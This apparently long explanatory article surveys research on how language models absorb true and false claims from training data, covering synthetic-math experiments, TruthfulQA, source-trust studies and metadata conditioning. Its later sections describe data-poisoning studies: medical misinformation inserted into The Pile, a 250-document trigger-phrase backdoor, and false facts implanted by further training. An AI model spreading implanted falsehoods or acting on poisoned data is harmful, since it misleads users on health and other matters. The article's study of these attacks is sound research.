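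Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. The correct share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent with random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent with coherent ones. These runs used a newer design. An older design with 413 million parameters showed hardly any advantage (51.2 percent), so the effect may depend on more than size. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. The study is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from computer-generated mathematics.

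### What happens when errors outnumber correct solutions

Random errors remain fairly harmless even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution a probability of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

A model is much more likely to prefer coherent errors when they are common in its training data. Krestnikov tested this by varying the errors' share of the data for the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

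| Coherent errors as a share of the data | Pairs won by the false version |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

These are percentages of problems, so they do not mean that the model gave the false version a probability of 0.72 or 0.90. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favor the more common version in every pair. Small models are less exact, and their probabilities vary from problem to problem. Even so, these results are much more direct evidence of a preference for the more common version than the trivia questions are, because both versions appear in the training data and only their frequencies change.

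Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by taking 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs, depending on model size.

These models had no other source of information about France. Training data from the whole web would also include train timetables, novels set in Paris and written descriptions of maps, most of which would contradict the altered paragraphs. The result therefore applies better to an isolated claim, such as a watch's release year, than to one connected to many other facts.

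Another test suggests that such connections help. Krestnikov took the problems with coherent errors and added steps that checked the results against other kinds of problem. Models then preferred the correct version in 70.9 percent of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5 percent at 86 million, compared with about half without the checks. He measured this only with the pairwise test, so splitting may account for some of the gain.

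### Is it simplicity?

The paper's title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. Lowering the training loss is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the corpus. A rule for correct solutions takes little space, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. A model might therefore favor correct solutions because they compress better, but this would not lead it to reject a false rule that is equally short.

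An earlier version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which each wrong solution followed a rule chosen at random from a set of false rules. The correct solution won 47 percent of pairs with one false rule and 79 percent with two. The whole increase came from splitting the false answers between two rules, since the share corrected for this was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two. The increase therefore doesn't show an effect of having to store which rule applied to which problem.

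A second test made a single false rule longer. The rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models favored simpler rules, the correct share should have risen as the table grew. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, respectively. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models reject more complex false rules more strongly.

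The first of these numbers is an exception to the main result. A one-entry table is a coherent rule because it always adds the same number, yet the correct solution had an advantage at every model size. It may matter that the rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

Predictability fits the results better than simplicity. In a later experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten table entries the false solution used, so a model could learn to predict the error. In the larger models, the share of correct solutions fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent, from about 55 percent with unpredictable errors. These models still preferred the correct solution to the false one in the corpus, and the lower share may be partly due to weaker arithmetic.

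A model may favor correct solutions over random errors because correct solutions follow rules it can learn, rather than because they are true. When a false rule was just as easy to learn, the preference for correct solutions usually disappeared.

### Popular misconceptions

Many popular misconceptions are repeated often and consistently. People who repeat the superstition about broken mirrors almost always say that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck, not six or nine. The true answer, that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck, probably appears less often because few people have a reason to write it down.

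Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on such beliefs with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94 percent of a 250-question sample truthfully.

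Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another model family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

Larger models scored worse partly because empty answers counted as truthful and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not leave the answer empty. Lin and colleagues had also discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model. The same trend appeared in other model families, for which they had not selected the questions, which suggests that the selection was not the whole explanation. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to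 turn it into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions was not the problem.

At the time, the result seemed to follow from the training objective, because a larger model predicts its corpus more accurately, including the misconceptions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, noted that the trend held across several model families, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classed it as unwanted imitation of the training data.

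*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), a preprint, compared models of different sizes in 14 families. Among the smaller models, TruthfulQA scores fell as reasoning scores rose, but among the larger ones both rose together. The size at which this changed differed between families. Phi and Gemma, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, showed no such decline at any size tested.

It is not clear why. A larger model may be better at distinguishing pages that repeat a superstition from pages that debunk it, and at following the debunking pages when it answers a factual question. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later corpora may contain the answers.

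The multiple-choice scores are also open to guessing. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could in theory pick the right answer 79.6 percent of the time without seeing the question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators replied that models scored about the same on a corrected version, so the earlier results are probably valid. They now recommend offering only two answers per question. But *Judging by the Cover* found that six surface features, such as word count and whether an answer starts with a negation, help identify the true answer even in that format. Larger models could therefore have improved partly by recognizing what a true answer usually looks like.

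## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

To follow the pages that debunk a misconception rather than those that repeat it, a model needs a way to tell them apart, such as their style or the name of the site. Nobody labels the reliable pages in a corpus, but reducing the pretraining loss can teach a model to infer who is writing.

Take the ten passages about gold again, eight with 79 and two with 78. Suppose five come from encyclopedias, which all have 79, and five from forum posts, of which three have 79 and two have 78. A model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart does best by giving 79 a probability of 0.8 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that recognizes encyclopedia text can give 79 a probability of 1 there and 0.6 in forum posts. Its average loss is

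0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.34.

This rewards the model for predicting what each kind of writer would say, including their mistakes, so it should still give 78 a probability of 0.4 in a forum post. That doesn't imply the model will answer a user's question the way an encyclopedia would. Here, *trust* means that claims from one source influence a model's answers more than similar claims from another.

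### Random tags as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from that source's later statements. The researchers used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, such as their occupation and nationality. In the training text, they replaced each name with a random alias, such as "xyz". A "definition", such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", linked an alias to a person. It began with one of two tags, meaningless six-character strings that each stood for a source.

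1. In the first stage, they trained the model on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases, always as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag did not. For example, one might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" fitted somebody else.
2. In the second stage, they trained it on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions. This time the definitions were correct under both tags.
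3. They then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately about aliases that had come with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage marked either tag as better, so the difference must come from the first. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was "small but significant" over 20 runs, and larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Training loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both sets equally well but made less use of the unreliable set when answering.

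The researchers also included a third tag, which the model first saw in the second stage. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. This is hard to explain. The model may have mainly learned to disregard the unreliable tag, but that doesn't explain why it did better with an unknown tag than with one that had always been reliable. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

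The basic effect also appeared in other language models, including Llama 2, and in an image network. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at a billion parameters. But it mostly disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag pushed the parameters in a direction more like that of the matching questions, so when the model learned a definition, its answers to those questions also improved. It is unclear why training produces this alignment. Under one theory, the effect should weaken when each training step uses more examples. It did weaken, but the model's answers also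 got worse in general.

The second explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to look up only one kind. The researchers could not read the tag of an alias's definition from the model's internal state while it processed a question, so the model probably doesn't recall the tag and then decide whether to use the definition.

In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain influence in the same way if enough text supports them. They also acknowledge that they used only toy data, and real pages seldom begin with a tag that perfectly predicts whether the page is right.

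### Truthful personas

Without tags, a model would have to recognize reliable writers from the text itself. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model can group writers who share a style and agree on certain facts. They call what the group has in common a *persona*. A model with a truthful persona could also be accurate on subjects where it has not learned a particular writer's views.

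The first test of this idea used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A simple classifier used Alpaca's internal state, after the model had processed a TruthfulQA question but before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F-score was about 65 percent, only slightly better than chance. The classifier may have used the question's style or a false assumption in it, so the result is only weak evidence that Alpaca represents a truthful kind of writer.

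They then trained Alpaca further on 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, including on a separate set of misconceptions from the BigBench benchmark.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
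| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

An answer about blood types contains no information about the climate, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training strengthened a truthful persona Alpaca already had. But they note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to answer "no" from the training questions. On the BigBench misconceptions, training on true answers added only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. The drop after training on false answers is much clearer.

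The better evidence comes from an arithmetic experiment in which the researchers controlled the whole corpus. Each example named an "agent", a letter from A to G, followed by an equation with one of four invented operators. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For one operator, for instance, 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In the training data, agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D to G used only three.

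The researchers made two versions of the corpus. In the first, A and B almost always used the true meanings and C the false ones. In the second, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model then had to complete equations in which D to G used the fourth operator.

After training on the first version, the model usually gave true results for G, which had been truthful about the other three operators, and false results for D, which had not. After training on the second version, it showed no such pattern and even tended to give false results for G. The two versions differed only in the behavior of A, B and C, so a model seems to carry truthfulness over to new subjects only if the corpus contains writers who are reliable across subjects.

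Real writers probably meet this condition only partly. A newspaper that reports elections accurately is likely to report floods accurately too, but a forum user who knows a lot about boilers may be wrong about vaccines. The experiment also identified each agent by a letter, whereas a model trained on the web often has to infer who wrote a text from its prose.

Joshi and colleagues found that the small model's internal state contained both the true and the false result, regardless of which agent the equation named. The model apparently computed both and then picked one. If larger models work the same way, learning to distrust a source changes a model's output without removing the source's claims from the model.

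### Site names in pretraining

Developers can make the task easier by telling the model where each document comes from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed in *Physics of Language Models* how much a simple label could help models memorize facts. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits the models stored. A birth city drawn from 200 possibilities, for example, takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

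The researchers then added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful token. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for these facts fell by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful document, much as a site name might appear there, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. They gave the models no explanation of what the token meant. More repetition also helped. At 1,000 exposures, capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3, even without the token.

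This experiment tested memory more than trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" here meant how often the documents covered a subject, not whether they agreed with other data. The token helped the models memorize repeated facts, and it would presumably help them memorize a frequently repeated falsehood too.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent after standard training. Its average matched that of a standard model trained on 50 percent more text. They also saw gains at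 sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they ran each experiment only once.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average was again 56.7. The benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which documents belong together, not from what the names mean. The researchers leave open whether the model learns which groups are useful or just organizes the text better.

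A second experiment comes closer to testing trust. It put a site name before the questions in a commonsense test and gave the model no worked examples. The model scored 60.9 percent with a trivia site's name, 54.7 with no name and 53.6 with the name of the message board 4chan. So it had learned that some names go with better answers. The test shows only that the name changes what the model writes, so the model may not have learned more from the trivia site's own pages.

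Later work has confirmed only part of this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their own method included the full web address with 90 percent of documents throughout training. They also tried to replicate the method of Gao and colleagues. The table gives average percentage scores on nine tests.

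| Training | Five worked examples in the prompt | No worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Address on 90 percent of documents | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Method of Gao and colleagues | 46.7 | 46.2 |

When given worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score. Without them, it had almost no advantage. The method of Gao and colleagues brought no gain, and Fan and colleagues think different data, models or test software may explain this.

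*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation for why prompt length matters. In experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden structure from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Presumably they learned less about recognizing a source from a few words because a label usually identified it.

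The studies differ on other labels. Fan and colleagues found no clear benefit from quality scores or topics, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that more finely graded quality scores sped up training about as much as addresses did. Combining these scores with addresses brought no further gain.

At least one released model was trained with such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example, and cites earlier findings that labels make training more efficient.

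More than one study has found the modest speedup from web addresses, though it seems to depend on the training method and the length of the prompt. The tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether a model trained with site names would be more likely to learn the right release year for the Casio watch when websites disagree.

### Sources shown in the prompt

Judging sources in a prompt is a different task because each claim appears with the name of its source. The model can use whatever it has learned about that source, even if the source's reputation had no effect on what the model learned in training.

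Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test). They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopædia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts. Each document came with a matching web address, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates, in percent, across sources or pairs of sources.

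| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an unreliable source has the answer | 99.3–99.8 | 37.3–71.3 | 99.2–100 |
| Choose between conflicting sources | 10.2–33.8 | 2.7–29.3 | 1.3–27.7 |
| Write a summary without using the less reliable source | 19.7–79.3 | 4.7–67.3 | 40.7–86.7 |

No model consistently followed the better source. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better, but larger models in the same family did not necessarily beat smaller ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

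The models usually chose the better source when two conflicted, so they could distinguish sources by quality. They had more trouble leaving out a claim from a poor source when nothing contradicted it. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant program that only the fan fiction mentioned. The models used Reddit most often in their summaries, but that isn't always a serious fault, because a forum post can be right and nothing in the prompt contradicted it.

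Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24 percent, but that includes the 22 percent of cases in which it said it didn't know, so it seems to have rarely given the wrong detail. When the researchers asked it to explain one of these "don't know" answers, it called Reuters more trustworthy but still declined to choose.

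Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured preferences between sources more directly. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. If A is the answer in the first table, the preference for that table's source is

P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

Subtracting the second term removes any preference for the answer itself. On average, over thousands of conflicts with the tables in both orders, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The facts were invented, so the test can't show whether these preferences lead to correct answers.

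The ranking reversed when the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's table once, with all 13 models favoring the social media claim. The repetition shifted their preference by 30.0 points on average. Attributing the two copies to different users shifted it only slightly more, by 33.9 points, and naming both users in a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the presence of a second user. The message-board users who counted every article about Joe Streater as separate evidence made a similar mistake.

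Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answers with and without repetition. Write U for a prompt without repetition, R for the same prompt with one table repeated, p₀ for the original model's answer probabilities and p for those of the model in training. The loss is

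L = 0.2 KL(p₀(U) ‖ p(U)) + 0.8 KL(p₀(U) ‖ p(R)),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second penalizes changes caused by repetition.

This training, together with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked on kinds of source that were not in the training data. But the repeated tables were exact copies, which a program could simply have deleted. It is much harder to recognize that several differently worded articles come from one press release.

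### When the trusted source is wrong

A good reputation is useful evidence if it reflects accuracy. Suppose an encyclopedia is right about 97 percent of facts of some kind and a forum post about 80 percent, and that each fact has only two possible versions. If *n* posts all contradict the encyclopedia and their errors are independent, the odds that the encyclopedia is right are

(0.97 / 0.03) × (0.20 / 0.80)ⁿ.

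If the posts merely copy each other, they count as one.

| Posts against the encyclopedia | Chance the encyclopedia is right, independent posts | Chance the encyclopedia is right, copied posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 34% | 89% |

Trusting the encyclopedia over a single post usually works, but a reader should believe the posts when three independent ones contradict it. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* counted copies of the same post as independent, so they abandoned the encyclopedia too easily.

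Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a case of the first. In one version of their experiment, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for 95 percent of people, and those with the unreliable tag for only 5 percent. The model then relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training data also contained five questions and answers about each alias, which contradicted the wrong definitions. If this happens in pretraining, a model could retain the BBC's wrong year for the Casio watch despite good evidence against it.

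Trusting a source by its name also gives people a reason to abuse that name. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that outside interests can capture an institution. On the web, posting on a trusted site can be enough to exploit its name. A hoax on Wikipedia has the same site name as the rest of the encyclopedia, and a comment planted under a newspaper article has the newspaper's address. Even full page addresses would not separate the comment from the article, since both are on the same page.

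## How far does a false claim reach inside a model?

A model that has learned a false claim from a hoax or a planted comment may repeat it only when a question closely resembles the training text. Or it may also use the claim in advice on a related subject, base a decision on it or defend it when a user objects. To find out which happens, researchers put false statements into training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

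### Vaccine misinformation in *The Pile*

Even a tiny amount of false text can measurably affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on *The Pile* after replacing some of its text with medical misinformation written by another language model. In one run, 2,000 false articles about vaccines replaced one million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent. Tangermann, in the Futurism report *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the result as "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

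That wording could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If 20 percent of the clean model's passages were harmful, a relative rise would bring the share to about 21 percent, and a rise in percentage points would bring it to 24.8 percent. Percentage points are more likely. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes 0.001 percent as the smallest dose with a statistically significant effect, and the reviewers read hundreds of passages, far too few to detect a rise from 20 to 21 percent.

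The model in that run had four billion parameters, and others in the study had 1.3 billion. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe the review as clinical and blinded, so the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage. The models completed short openings, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety" or "dangers". Some of these openings invite a list of harms, so harmful text may be less common in ordinary conversations.

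The altered models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests, including three medical question sets and two medical sections of MMLU. In these tests, a model only has to choose among a few given answers, and the questions cover all of medicine, so few would touch on the false claims. Models this small also probably score not far above guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to drop.

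Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking what a model writes. Their program uses GPT-4 to break a passage into simple statements, such as "aspirin may treat headache", and searches for each one in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. A statement without a match counts as possible misinformation. The program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful.

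These figures overstate how well the program works. Together with its overall accuracy of 78.1 percent, they imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the program flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only one passage in ten were harmful, about 15 percent of the passages it flagged would be harmful.

Three simpler remedies did not significantly reduce harmful text: an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, a relevant research abstract in the prompt, and further training on medical questions and answers. But nobody had trained these models to follow instructions, so the remedies might work better on a chatbot that has had that training.

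The supplement also rates the parts of *The Pile* by how easily outsiders could add false text to them. It classifies Wikipedia as stable, despite some risk from vandalism of less popular articles, and the open copy of WebText as vulnerable.

As with the atomic number of gold, the share of vaccine passages that are false probably matters more than the 0.001 percent of the whole corpus. The number of documents can also matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to change models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. However, those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase that presumably appeared in no other documents, so no other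 text taught a different response, whereas many true passages contradict a false claim about vaccines.

### Further training of finished models

Training from scratch is expensive, so most studies of false claims take a finished model and train it further. This is fairly close to what happens when a developer updates a model with new text, but it is a weaker guide to pretraining. The finished model has usually learned the true version already, and is trained on the false one afterwards, often with little other text. In pretraining, both versions are mixed together among trillions of tokens. Such experiments can show what a model does with a false claim once it has learned it, but not how many false pages an ordinary corpus would have to contain for the model to learn it.

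Churina and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on statements about the study's 52 facts, and varied the share of false ones. The table shows how often the models wrote the false answer. It also shows the average log ratio of the true answer to the false one, measured near the output of the three-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the log ratio for a model that exactly matches the shares of true and false statements in its training data.

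| False share of the training text | Written answers that were false | Average log ratio | Log ratio if the model matched the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The models generally favored the majority version, and the three-billion-parameter model favored it by more than its share of the training statements. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models still wrote true answers somewhat more often than false ones, although the average log ratio favored the false version. A few questions on which the models strongly preferred the false answer could explain that average. The paper's summary reports more than 55 percent false answers when anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the statements were false, which doesn't fit its own results for 50 percent.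 The models' preferences also tended to flip suddenly after long stretches of training with little change.

The researchers read the model's provisional answer after each layer to find where in the network this happens. When at least half the statements were false, the false answer became more likely than the true one mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. They also copied internal states from a clean model into the altered one. This worked best in the last eight layers and restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases.

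The model selects its next token in those layers, so copying a state from them comes close to copying the clean model's answer and does not show that the false claim is stored there. On some questions, the model also went wrong in much earlier layers. On one, where the two answers were zebra and okapi, its preference had reversed by layer 9.

The models kept giving false answers when the questions were reworded, but the effect carried over only partly to Russian. There, the models gave fewer true answers than before, but the new answers were more often unclear than false. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply after training with false statements, and much less after training without them. Scores on TruthfulQA hardly changed, and the seven-billion-parameter model got better at formal logic when 10 percent of the statements were false.

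False facts seem unlikely to improve a model's logic, so the training probably changed these models in other ways too. When the researchers asked for reasons, models early in training produced coherent justifications for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later in training, they still gave the false answers but produced repetitive fragments instead of reasons. Some of the apparent spread of false claims may therefore be general damage from such narrow training.

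### Does the model defend the claim?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, worked mainly with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents for each claim were consistent with one another, so the errors were coherent, like the false rules in Krestnikov's mathematics problems.

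One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases. Across the 24 claims, the trained models' answers usually fit the false version, except when it was absurd. Stating the false claim in the original model's prompt had a similar effect.

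The two methods differed much more when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, while the models that had the claim only in their prompt often dropped it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried training models to accept whatever facts a prompt contains. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the models still dropped the facts when challenged over several turns. A user can therefore probably argue a chatbot out of a false claim from a retrieved page more easily than out of one it learned in training.

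Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce false answers either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tried different ways of extending its reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still answered 450 °F.

Plausibility made a large difference to how far a claim reached. The researchers grouped their claims into false versions of events after the model's training data ended, false versions of somewhat earlier events, subtle technical errors and obvious falsehoods. One obvious falsehood was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

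Models' internal states show a similar pattern. Slocum and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate true statements from false ones about ordinary subjects. When they applied it to the planted claims, it usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

They then made the test stricter by training probes on true and false planted claims in a smaller model with eight billion parameters. These probes picked out most of the falsehoods, but none about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false, because the planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

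The wrong release year for the Casio watch is an isolated claim and resembles the plausible false claims. If these results carry over to pretraining, a model that had learned the wrong year would probably keep giving it when challenged.

### From a false capital to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false answer leads to a wrong decision. They trained eight models further on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matching control models received the same training with the true capital in those statements. Each model then played a game, Guess the Capital, that had not appeared in its training:

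1. A board shows eight cities. They include the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions without seeing the whole board. A question might be whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. Each city has its own pattern of seven answers, the ones that would be correct if it were the capital. A fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

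The next table gives percentages averaged over five training runs per model. The direct test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two capitals after openings such as "The capital of France is".

| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred | False capital chosen in the game, control | False capital chosen in the game, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
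|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

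The models favored the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of the direct tests, but in the game they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls did.

The game's design accounts for part of this gap. Any two cities' patterns differ in four of the seven answers, so the rule can correct a single mistake. Berlin can rank above Paris only if the model favors Berlin on at least three of those four questions, or on two if the tie-break also goes to Berlin. But the gap also appears in single questions, where the smallest model favored the false capital on 42.4 percent of boards. That is clearly above the 27 to 29 percent for clean models but far below the 100 percent in the direct test. Unlike the game, the direct test also uses sentences much like those in the training text.

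Game accuracy often fell by more than the increase in false choices can explain. Gemma's accuracy fell 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest pattern may belong to a third city.

The two smallest models also fit the arithmetic of the gold example well. Their training text kept 465 true statements about each country. When Tian and Rizoiu added 500 false ones, a nearly even split, these models preferred the false capital in 54.5 percent of cases. With 1,000 false ones, they preferred it every time. (At that dose, false statements made up about 35 percent of the training text, far more than any single false claim would in a real corpus.)

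A correct direct answer didn't guarantee correct decisions either. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true to the false capital on 63 boards, including 26 about countries for which it still passed the direct test. In those 26 cases, its preference for the truth had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. A test that records only which answer the model favors would miss this drop.

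A model can also be more likely to use a false fact if it first writes the fact down. Tian and Rizoiu asked three altered models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the currency or continent of the false capital for 63 of 231 questions when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they had to give just the answer.

The controls matter because any further training can make a model worse. In a separate experiment, a Qwen3.5 model lost 4.39 points on MMLU after training on a false claim about a capital city, but a copy trained on the true claim lost nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference could easily be chance.

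### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation usually contains more than one claim. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. Police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

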